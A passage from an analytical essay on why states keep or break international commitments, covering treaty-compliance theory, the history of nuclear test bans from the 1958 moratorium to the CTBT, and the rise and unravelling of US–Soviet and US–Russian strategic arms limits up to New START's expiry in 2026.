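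Chayes and Chayes give several reasons to expect states to comply with treaties. Officials have limited time, so they usually follow an established rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages again. Long negotiations help fit a treaty to its parties' interests, and sometimes change what governments think those interests are. A legal commitment also makes a breach more serious. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty in place, the United States would have responded with limited military or political measures. Building the same system in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have damaged the whole relationship between the two countries.

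Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can verify a general tendency to comply, and treat it as a working assumption. They also accept that an agreement can fail even when its members comply. Members of the International Whaling Convention fully observed their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Both sides of the debate accept that states mostly sign treaties they expect to keep, but they disagree about what it would take to keep a more demanding one. Oil pollution from tankers is a disputed case. From 1954 to 1978, the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges were often several times the legal limit. After 1978, new rules required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Supporters of Chayes and Chayes credit the change to transparency,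 since an inspector can check a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Better inspection and heavier penalties arrived together, so the case can't show which mattered more.

Other cases look more like deliberate cheating. A Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced under the naval treaty negotiated in Washington after the First World War, which ambiguity doesn't explain. Rich countries could have monitored their fishing fleets, but saw little reason to restrain them while other countries' fleets ignored the rules. Downs and colleagues chose these cases as counterexamples and don't claim they are typical. Chayes and Chayes may well be right about the average breach, but if most treaties require little, the average breach is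 a poor guide to what would happen under a much stricter treaty.

Even so, there are other ways to sustain a deeper agreement besides heavier penalties. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. If a first agreement makes the next cut cheaper, it can also reduce the temptation to cheat.

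### Binding rules that ask for less

Raustiala argues that efforts to make a commitment legally binding can also weaken its content. A government that would accept an ambitious target in a pledge may insist on a lower target or weaker monitoring in a treaty. Suppose a group of states would pledge to cut a pollutant by 40 per cent, but would accept only a 15 per cent cut as a legal duty. If they delivered three-quarters of the pledge, they would cut the pollutant by 30 per cent, twice what full compliance with the treaty would achieve.

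The features that encourage compliance also increase the parties' combined losses if one of them violates the agreement, as Guzman notes in *The Design of International Agreements*. Governments unsure whether they can meet a target may therefore leave those features out or agree to an easier target.

A shallow treaty can be hard to improve. As Chayes and Chayes note, formal amendments must be ratified the same way as the original treaty, so a dissatisfied party can block or avoid them. Where an amendment needs unanimous consent, any one party can stop a low target from being raised, just as it could stop a high target set by a few willing founders from being lowered. Drafters can reduce this problem by putting technical details in an annex that the parties can change by vote, or by giving an institution the power to interpret the text. The International Monetary Fund's board used this kind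 of power to decide that it could attach economic conditions to a country's use of the fund's money.

The parties with the most influence over an agreement's text may also have to change the least. Raustiala notes that powerful states can usually shape commitments to their liking, so weaker states tend to do more of the adjusting. Companies that made an early promise may have a similar advantage when legislators ask how a law would work, because they have the data and experienced staff.

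Some of those companies will want a law. One motive Innes and Sam list is to prompt stricter standards that raise rivals' costs. A company with that motive has no reason to prevent the law, but it will want the law to require equipment it already owns, and it will oppose a later rule that makes that equipment obsolete. The public may still get a binding rule sooner than it would have without the company's support. Legislators can limit the company's influence by setting a target for results and letting each firm decide how to reach it.

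### Telling forestalling from preparation

The size of a promise is a poor guide to its purpose. The firms in the pollution example made a large and expensive cut entirely to prevent a law. A better guide is how signatories respond when someone proposes writing their promise into law.

If a company that is keeping its promise lobbies against a statute imposing the same duty on it and its competitors, it probably values the freedom to stop. But it may have more innocent reasons, since the bill may go further than the promise, fix the details of a practice that is still changing, or punish honest mistakes. An observer can compare the promise and the bill clause by clause, and check whether the company has proposed wording it would accept. Its trade association's lobbying counts too, because a company can praise a bill in public while paying others to oppose it. Supporting a national law only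 if it overrides stricter state laws also counts.

| Evidence | More consistent with forestalling | More consistent with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Codification of the same duty | Signatories oppose it and offer no alternative text | Signatories support it or propose workable wording |
| Use of the promise in lobbying | Signatories cite it as a reason not to legislate | Signatories cite it as a model for legislation |
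| Information | Outsiders can't see what signatories did or what it cost | Signatories publish results that a legislator could use |
| Companies that promised nothing | Signatories show little interest in binding them | Signatories ask for rules that cover them |
| After the threat of a law recedes | Signatories loosen the promise or spend less on it | Signatories keep to it or extend it |

When European car makers promised in 1998 to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, EU legislation was possible, so they could have been preparing for a law or trying to prevent one. A company's behavior after a bill fails helps show which purpose it had. A company that was preparing for the law may slow down once it no longer expects one, but it has little reason to undo work it has already paid for if the running costs are low. A company that made the promise only to stop the bill will keep it only while dropping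 it might bring the bill back.

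## Did partial limits on nuclear testing lead to a full ban?

In 1958, governments first made a voluntary commitment to stop nuclear tests. Later treaties limited where they could test and how large the explosions could be, and in 1996 negotiators finished a treaty that bans every nuclear explosion. Decades after the first commitment, that treaty still isn't in force, although nearly every state behaves as if it were.

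### The moratorium of 1958–61

Pressure for a ban came from fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion in the open air spreads over long distances. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with almost twice the expected power and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Further tests kept fallout in the news, and by 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were exploding more than a hundred weapons a year.

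In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if others did too. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), they concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year. On 31 October, after hurrying through a last batch of tests, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a permanent ban.

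By the spring of 1960, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had almost agreed on a treaty banning all nuclear tests except small underground ones, which a voluntary moratorium would cover. Their leaders still had to settle how long the moratorium would last and how many inspections each country would accept. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the leaders' summit in Paris ended without an agreement.

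Soviet and American military leaders wanted to resume testing. The Soviet Union did so in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and exploded 58 weapons in the atmosphere by the end of the year. The United States resumed underground tests the same month and atmospheric tests in April 1962. There were 178 tests worldwide in 1962, still the most in any year. Tests averaged 63 a year from 1959 to 1962, compared with 55 in 1957, so the moratorium seems to have postponed tests more than it prevented them.

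The collapse of the voluntary testing moratorium in 1961 made another voluntary commitment harder to secure. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) recorded that after 1961 the United States opposed every proposal to suspend underground tests without a formal agreement.

### Twenty inspections or three

Monitors could detect an atmospheric explosion from outside the country, but a small underground one looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet Union suspected the inspectors would be spies. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Burr and Montford, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency record the following offers.

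| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | About 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2 or 3 |
| February–April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | None |

The figure of 20 inspections came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 of them a year. If five of the 100 were secret tests and inspectors picked sites at random, 20 inspections would have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one test, seven would have a 31 per cent chance, and three would have a 14 per cent chance. Intelligence about where to look would improve those odds. A fairly small risk of being caught might also deter a government from cheating, which is why some American officials were willing to accept an imperfect system.

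Part of the American demand rested on a mistaken estimate. After a series of underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts concluded that small earthquakes in the Soviet Union were much more common than the Geneva experts had assumed. Burr and Montford report that the estimate was far too high, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made things worse. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet side concluded that the United States would accept two to four inspections, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy agreeing to that number. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

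Kennedy was privately willing to consider six inspections, or even five, so by early 1963 the two sides were only a few inspections apart. But both governments also had other reasons for reluctance. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought keeping America's lead required tests in every environment, so better inspections wouldn't have met their objection.

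### Kennedy's pause and the treaty of 1963

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. This pause resembles Osgood's GRIT. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests and therefore needed no inspections. He had rejected similar Western proposals several times since 1959.

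The pause was probably only part of the reason for the treaty. The United States gave up little by pausing, because it had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November. The Soviet Union had just finished an even larger series and tested nothing in 1963. By Kydd's reasoning, the promise was weak evidence of good intentions. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which was determined to test a bomb of its own. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty partly to isolate the Chinese.

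When the talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection. The negotiators turned to the limited ban and finished it in ten days. The Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

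Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs' support to win that vote. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, explain that he got it by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. A first agreement can give people a stake in extending it, but this one came with years of funding for people whose work depended on underground testing, which it did not ban.

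### Testing before and after the treaty

The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* reproduces yearly counts from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The atmospheric totals below include the few underwater tests.

| Country | Atmospheric, 1945–63 | Underground, 1945–63 | Atmospheric, 1964–96 | Underground, 1964–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
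| Soviet Union/Russia | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 461 | 141 | 69 | 1,377 |

The three original parties stopped atmospheric testing completely. France and China never signed the treaty, and France continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and China until 1980. The original parties carried out 1,199 more tests underground, about twice as many as all their tests up to the end of 1963. The National Security Archive (2013) published documents showing that American and Soviet underground tests sometimes released radioactive gases and particles that crossed borders.

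The treaty moved testing underground, but it may well also have slowed the Soviet programme for a while. The Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests before the treaty, and underground testing was more expensive. It carried out nine tests in 1964 and never more than 31 in any later year, compared with 79 tests of all kinds in 1962, although that year was exceptional because both sides were catching up after the moratorium. The move underground was a smaller change for the United States, which had already conducted more than half of its 1962 tests there.

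Kimball and Boese also argue that the treaty eased public pressure for a full ban by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. They don't measure the change in opinion, but the argument is plausible. Pressure over fallout had influenced governments before. In 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Underground tests gave people at home and abroad much less reason to complain.

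Officials remained interested, however. President Johnson included a full ban in his 1964 programme, and in July 1965 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency circulated three proposals for further limits. Under the first, a state that suspected a hidden test could demand an inspection, and withdraw from the treaty if the other side refused. The second would ban all tests above a certain seismic magnitude, with no inspections. The third kept a yearly quota of inspections, but detection had improved so much that three inspections would now be as effective as seven in 1963.

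Khrushchev had once offered three inspections, but he lost power in 1964. His successors rejected even technical talks and said that the obstacles were political. The Joint Chiefs objected that the Soviet Union could learn a great deal from tests too small to detect, and that inspections wouldn't help if nobody knew a test had taken place. More public pressure might have helped an American president overrule the Chiefs, but it seems less likely that it would have changed minds in Moscow.

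### Size limits and a blocked amendment

The next limits came in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It forbids underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts at ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to explosions for civil engineering, because a state could otherwise disguise a weapons test as one. Neither treaty entered into force until 1990.

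These treaties limited the size of tests but not their number. The two countries carried out 43 tests in 1974 and 50 in 1978. A limit that high also did little to bring a full ban closer, because the unresolved dispute was about detecting explosions a small fraction of that size.

In August 1985 the Soviet Union unilaterally stopped testing nuclear weapons. The United States did not join in and carried out 14 tests in 1986. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and exploded 23 devices that year. It had shown that, even without a deal, a pause was possible, but it had no way to make the United States want one.

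Other countries then tried to turn the 1963 treaty itself into a full ban. In 1988, six of them, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed an amendment extending it to underground tests, and enough parties backed the proposal to force a conference in January 1991. But an amendment needs approval from a majority of the parties, including all three original ones, which gives each of those three a veto. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the United States made clear it would block any change.

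### From the moratoria of the 1990s to the CTBT

The end of the Cold War changed what the nuclear powers wanted. The Soviet Union announced a new testing moratorium in October 1991, followed by France in April 1992 and the United States in October 1992. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in 1994. As in 1958, a voluntary halt came shortly before serious talks on a permanent ban, but this time the countries were no longer preparing for war with one another.

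The halt was incomplete. France broke its moratorium in 1995 and carried out six more tests, the last in January 1996. China continued testing until July of that year. Both then signed the treaty. They seem to have finished the tests they wanted before accepting a ban, much as the three powers had rushed to test before the pause of 1958. Unlike the Soviet tests of 1961, France's breach didn't end the other moratoria.

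The negotiators worked in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which takes decisions by consensus. The talks ended in August 1996 without unanimity, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", however small and wherever it takes place.

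### Forty-four necessary ratifications

Supporters had got round the veto in Geneva, but the treaty's text in effect gives a veto to each of 44 named states, because it enters into force only after all of them have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear technology when the negotiators drew up the list. According to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, but the 179 do not include nine of the 44.

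| Status | States among the 44 |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then withdrew the ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

If the treaty had required ratification by any 100 states, it would have become law long ago. The 44-state rule ensures that no country has to give up testing permanently while a nuclear-capable rival remains free to test. But it also lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect for the others, even if that state never wanted a treaty.

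The US Senate rejected the CTBT in October 1999, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against, well short of the two-thirds of votes needed for approval. Critics argued, as they had in 1963, that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests. Kennedy had been able to answer that his 1963 treaty did not cover those tests.

### A ban that works without being in force

The CTBT has not entered into force, but its signatories set up a commission to prepare for it and began to build the monitoring system it requires. In Chernenko's November 2026 interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, the commission's head, Robert Floyd, said that more than 90 per cent of the 337 planned facilities were ready. The facilities monitor tremors and sound in the air and oceans, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The data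 go to Vienna, where every signatory can use them.

The commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test until the treaty enters into force. Such inspections were the issue that divided Kennedy and Khrushchev. For now, the commission can only rehearse them. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising an inspection in Namibia.

Nuclear testing has also nearly stopped. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists ten tests since the treaty opened for signature, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had not signed it. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the world passed its longest period without a nuclear explosion since 1945.

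The treaty is only part of the reason that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China stopped testing. The first three had carried out their last tests before negotiations began. The treaty's influence is clearer in France and China, which both stopped within months of signing. For all five, the monitoring network has made a secret test much riskier, and a signatory that tested openly would break a rule that most countries have ratified.

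### Russia's withdrawal and the American threat to test

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023. It said it wanted the same status as the United States, which had signed but not ratified. This was a legal reversal, but it had little practical effect because the treaty wasn't in force. Russia still runs its 32 monitoring facilities, the last of which it finished after withdrawing its ratification, and sends the data to the treaty's organization in Vienna.

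A more serious challenge came in October 2025, when President Trump said he had instructed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons. Some listeners therefore thought Trump meant missile tests, and later remarks by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not make clear which he meant. In November President Putin ordered preparations for Russian tests. His deputy foreign minister said that Russia would test only if the United States did first, as AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reported.

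The dispute is again partly about verification. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity, a method known as decoupling. American opponents of a ban had already raised this possibility in 1958. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the American allegations against China.

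By November 2026 no state had resumed nuclear explosions. Mehr News' *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* reported that Iran, one of the nine missing states, argued that month that Trump's remarks violated a signatory's duty not to undermine a treaty before it enters into force. But Trump's first administration had already said that it would not seek ratification, which probably released the United States from that duty. The legal barrier to an American test is therefore weak, and the fear that others would follow is probably a stronger one. A single American test would give Russia the reason to test that it has said it is waiting for, and Floyd expects other countries to join in.

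### What the first step caused

The 1963 treaty was the main reason the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not resume atmospheric testing. Kennedy's own pause applied only while no other country tested in the atmosphere, and China did so in October 1964. Without a treaty, the United States could have declared its promise void after sixteen months, and the Soviet Union could have used the same excuse. Under the treaty, neither country resumed atmospheric testing, although China and France carried out 69 atmospheric tests between them.

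The treaty could have delayed a full ban only if one was available, and in July 1963 one almost certainly wasn't. The State Department's record of the first day of talks in Moscow shows that Khrushchev refused all inspections before the parties had agreed on anything else. It is therefore unlikely that the treaty removed his reason to compromise, although the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency dates the withdrawal of his inspection offer to after the signing. By July 1963, eight years of public alarm about fallout had also failed to produce a full ban.

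The argument that the partial treaty delayed a full ban is stronger for the years after 1965. American officials needed fewer inspections by then, and without the partial treaty, continued fallout might have forced the two governments to resume negotiations. But that would have required years of further atmospheric tests, with no assurance that a treaty would follow. Burr and Montford cite a tentative US government study from 2001, which found that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Given that toll, the partial treaty seems worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of an earlier full ban.

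It is harder to credit the 1963 treaty with the CTBT, which came 33 years later. The attempt to convert the treaty into a full ban failed, and the end of the Cold War explains the CTBT's timing much better. The technical work of the first moratorium is more clearly connected to the CTBT. The Geneva experts of 1958 asked for 170 monitoring posts, and the CTBT's network includes 170 seismic stations, though the match may be a coincidence. A full ban would probably have reached the General Assembly in the 1990s even without the 1963 treaty, but people would have inhaled much more fallout by then.

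## Why did limits on strategic weapons accumulate and then unravel?

In 1969, six years after the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on strategic weapons, the nuclear weapons each could use to strike the other's territory. These are long-range land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers. The two countries, with Russia later replacing the Soviet Union, signed a series of agreements over the next four decades. The last one expired in February 2026.

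| Agreement | Main limit for each side | Verification | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers: 1,710 American, about 2,350 Soviet | Satellites and other national means | Binding until 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each, cut to one site in 1974 | The same | Binding until the US left in 2002 |
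| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | The same, with counting rules and agreed data | Never in force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | On-site inspections and data exchange | Binding until 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspections, data exchange and missile-test data | Binding 1994–2009 |
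| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 | None of its own | Binding 2003–2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchange and notices | Binding 2011–2026 |

### From satellites to inspectors

The SALT I negotiators avoided the long-running dispute over inspections by limiting only what a satellite could photograph. Missile silos take a long time to build and submarines have to return to port, so each side could count the other's silos and submarines from orbit. Both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them, and set up a joint commission to hear complaints.

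Satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, so the SALT II negotiators agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with several separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. The rule overstated some forces, but each side could apply it by watching the other's tests. The Soviet Union also supplied official figures for its own forces, whereas in the SALT I talks both delegations had worked largely from American estimates.

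In the INF Treaty, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the inspections that Khrushchev had refused in 1963. Each country listed where its missiles were, and inspectors checked the lists and watched 2,692 missiles being destroyed. For 13 years, each side also kept a team stationed outside one of the other's missile factories.

START I combined these methods. Its negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and let inspectors look under the nose cone to confirm that a missile carried no more than that number. Under New START, each side declared the actual number on every missile, and inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. Inspectors carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020.

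These methods are good evidence that parties learn from a limited agreement how to verify a fuller one. They explain less about why governments wanted the fuller one. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors mainly because Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, not because of its experience with SALT.

The Moscow Treaty interrupted the progress. It did not define which warheads counted, and its ceiling applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. For verification, the United States and Russia relied on START I, which ended in 2009. Inspections then stopped for 14 months until New START entered into force. The two presidents promised to keep working "in the spirit of" START I during the gap. Both sides kept that voluntary commitment, but New START was almost finished when they made it.

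### More warheads on the same number of missiles

Critics of the early agreements point out that SALT I capped launchers just as both sides were learning to put several warheads on each missile, a technology known as MIRV. Both could do so without breaking the agreement. The United States fitted 550 of its land-based missiles with three warheads each, for a total of 1,650 warheads instead of 550. The Soviet Union eventually put up to ten on each of its 308 heaviest missiles, for as many as 3,080.

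SALT II restrained this growth only loosely. It allowed 820 land-based missiles with multiple warheads and at most ten warheads on each, or up to 8,200 in theory on those missiles alone. The real maximum was lower because existing types could carry no more warheads than they had carried in tests. Even so, this supports Downs and colleagues' argument that states can comply perfectly with a treaty that requires little of them.

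But SALT I didn't start the MIRV programmes. The United States first tested the technology in 1968 and began deploying it in 1970. During the talks, each government proposed restrictions the other would refuse. The Americans wanted inspectors, while the Soviets wanted to ban production but not testing, and nobody could verify a production ban from outside. Once the agreement had capped launchers, adding warheads was the obvious way to expand the missile forces. The cap probably directed the competition towards MIRVs more than it increased the competition. Without it, the two countries could have built more missiles and put more warheads on them too.

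### Keeping to SALT II without ratifying it

President Carter signed SALT II in June 1979, but asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Ronald Reagan, who had called the treaty fatally flawed, told the Soviet government in 1982 that he would not seek ratification. His notice ended any duty the United States had as a signatory. But as Guzman and Meyer recount, Reagan promised to abide by the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did.

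The treaty limits that both sides respected were mostly those that stopped them from adding weapons. When they signed the treaty, the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States had 2,283. If the treaty had entered into force, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250 of its launchers and bombers by 1981, but the Soviets never made that cut.

Complying still meant giving up weapons. In 1985 the United States took an older missile submarine out of service to make room for a new one under the limit on missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union also dismantled older submarines as it launched new ones. Each government could check on the other by satellite, and each knew that exceeding the limits would release the other from them. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can be expected to cooperate under these conditions, even without a legal obligation.

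Verification was also where the arrangement began to fail. Reagan's officials accused the Soviet Union of encrypting data from its missile tests and of developing two new types of land-based missile when the treaty allowed one. In May 1986 Reagan announced that he would no longer base decisions on SALT II, and that November the US Air Force armed one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed. Voluntary observance had by then outlasted the legal obligation, which would have expired at the end of 1985 had the treaty entered into force. Talks on new agreements continued, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

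### The promises of 1991

The largest reciprocal promises in the series covered tactical weapons, the shorter-range nuclear arms that none of the strategic treaties limited. On 27 September 1991, a few weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, extended them in January 1992. These promises are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

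START I had taken nine years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union had only three months left, so a treaty probably could not have moved so many tactical weapons in time. By May 1992, all of them had been withdrawn from the newly independent republics to Russia. The initiatives resemble Osgood's GRIT, although Bush's first move was far larger than Osgood recommended.

But neither government had to tell the other how many weapons it held or had destroyed, and neither let inspectors check. American officials later complained that Russia hadn't finished the cuts it promised for its ground forces. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate, with little confidence, that Russia has about 1,794 non-strategic warheads. The United States has about 200. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called the imbalance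 an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

Later attempts to bring tactical weapons into a treaty failed. Russia had come to depend on them more as its conventional forces weakened, and the United States had few left to trade. The promises of 1991 may have contributed to this failure, because the United States gave up most of its tactical weapons without securing a count of Russia's.

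### How the treaties ended

The United States made the first major withdrawal, from the ABM Treaty. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal, saying that it prevented the United States from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or hostile smaller states. In June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never entered into force. The two countries still signed the Moscow Treaty and New START, but neither treaty restored the ban.

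The INF Treaty ended after a long dispute over cheating. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, at a range the treaty prohibited. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Kristensen and colleagues report that debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had used the missile there. The debris shows that the missile was in service, but not how far it flew in the disputed tests.

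After the INF Treaty ended, Russia offered a voluntary moratorium under which it would not deploy missiles the treaty had banned in any region where the United States had none. NATO governments dismissed the offer because they thought Russia had already deployed one such missile, the 9M729. Russia dropped the moratorium in August 2025.

In 2020 the first Trump administration offered to extend New START for a short period if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on all warheads, but Russia refused. Joe Biden extended the treaty for five years soon after taking office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian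 arms control ends with the expiration* (2026).

Russia stopped sending data about its nuclear forces, and the United States responded in kind. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported that the halt included notices of missile tests, though Russia soon said it would still give notice of launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Russia did not use the treaty's withdrawal clause, and it promised to respect the numerical limits. The limits were still legally binding, but in practice they had become a promise that the United States could check only from a distance.

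### The offer to keep the limits without the treaty

The parties couldn't extend New START again, because its text allowed only one extension. On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to its central limits for a year after it expired. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that he made this conditional on the United States acting "in a similar spirit". The offer did not include verification.

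Trump said the proposal sounded "like a good idea". By January 2026, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes, his view was "if it expires, it expires". In Abu Dhabi, American and Russian officials reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement, but only Russia confirmed it. The treaty expired on 5 February, and Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one. Christopher Yeaw, another senior State Department official, later said the United States had rejected Putin's offer. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the limits only while the United States did.

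Russia has therefore made a voluntary commitment, but the United States has not. Each side's actual conduct is harder to establish. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the ceiling. The State Department later concluded that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for parts of 2024 but had not done so on a large scale.

Kristensen and colleagues judge that Russia still appears to be below the limits. Their estimate of 1,796 deployed strategic warheads includes about 200 at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently. The missile warheads alone add up to 1,596, slightly above the old ceiling, but an outside estimate isn't accurate enough to settle a difference of a few dozen.

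Kristensen and colleagues estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads, roughly 1,370 of them on ballistic missiles. Counted by New START's rules, this was below the treaty's ceiling. The US military has since shown that it could deploy more. In March 2026 it tested a land-based missile with two re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. New START would have allowed the test, but every deployed American land-based missile carried a single warhead at the time.

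In August 2026 Interfax quoted Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as saying that the Americans had kept a "free hand" to exceed the old limits "at any moment". He would probably have accused them of exceeding the limits if Russia had evidence of it. As far as public evidence shows, both countries were still close to or below the limits in late 2026.

This restraint may have more to do with the time and money needed to expand the arsenals than with the Russian promise. Both countries planned their new forces around the New START limits and can't change them quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could put weapons on its bombers within days or weeks. Adding perhaps 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months, and fully loading its land-based missiles would take years. If both sides used all their spare capacity, their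 deployed arsenals could nearly double.

That capacity exists because the treaties removed warheads from missiles without eliminating the missiles. New START's cuts left empty places on existing missiles, and both countries kept spare warheads in storage to fill them. INF was harder to reverse because it eliminated the missiles themselves.

### Which causes mattered most?

Cheating best explains the end of the INF Treaty, but it explains less about the end of New START. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) argues that Russia had flouted New START for years and stopped implementing it in 2023, so keeping its limits would have bound only the United States. Russia did abandon the verification rules, but it offered to keep the numerical limits if the United States did the same, and American intelligence found at most a small breach of them.

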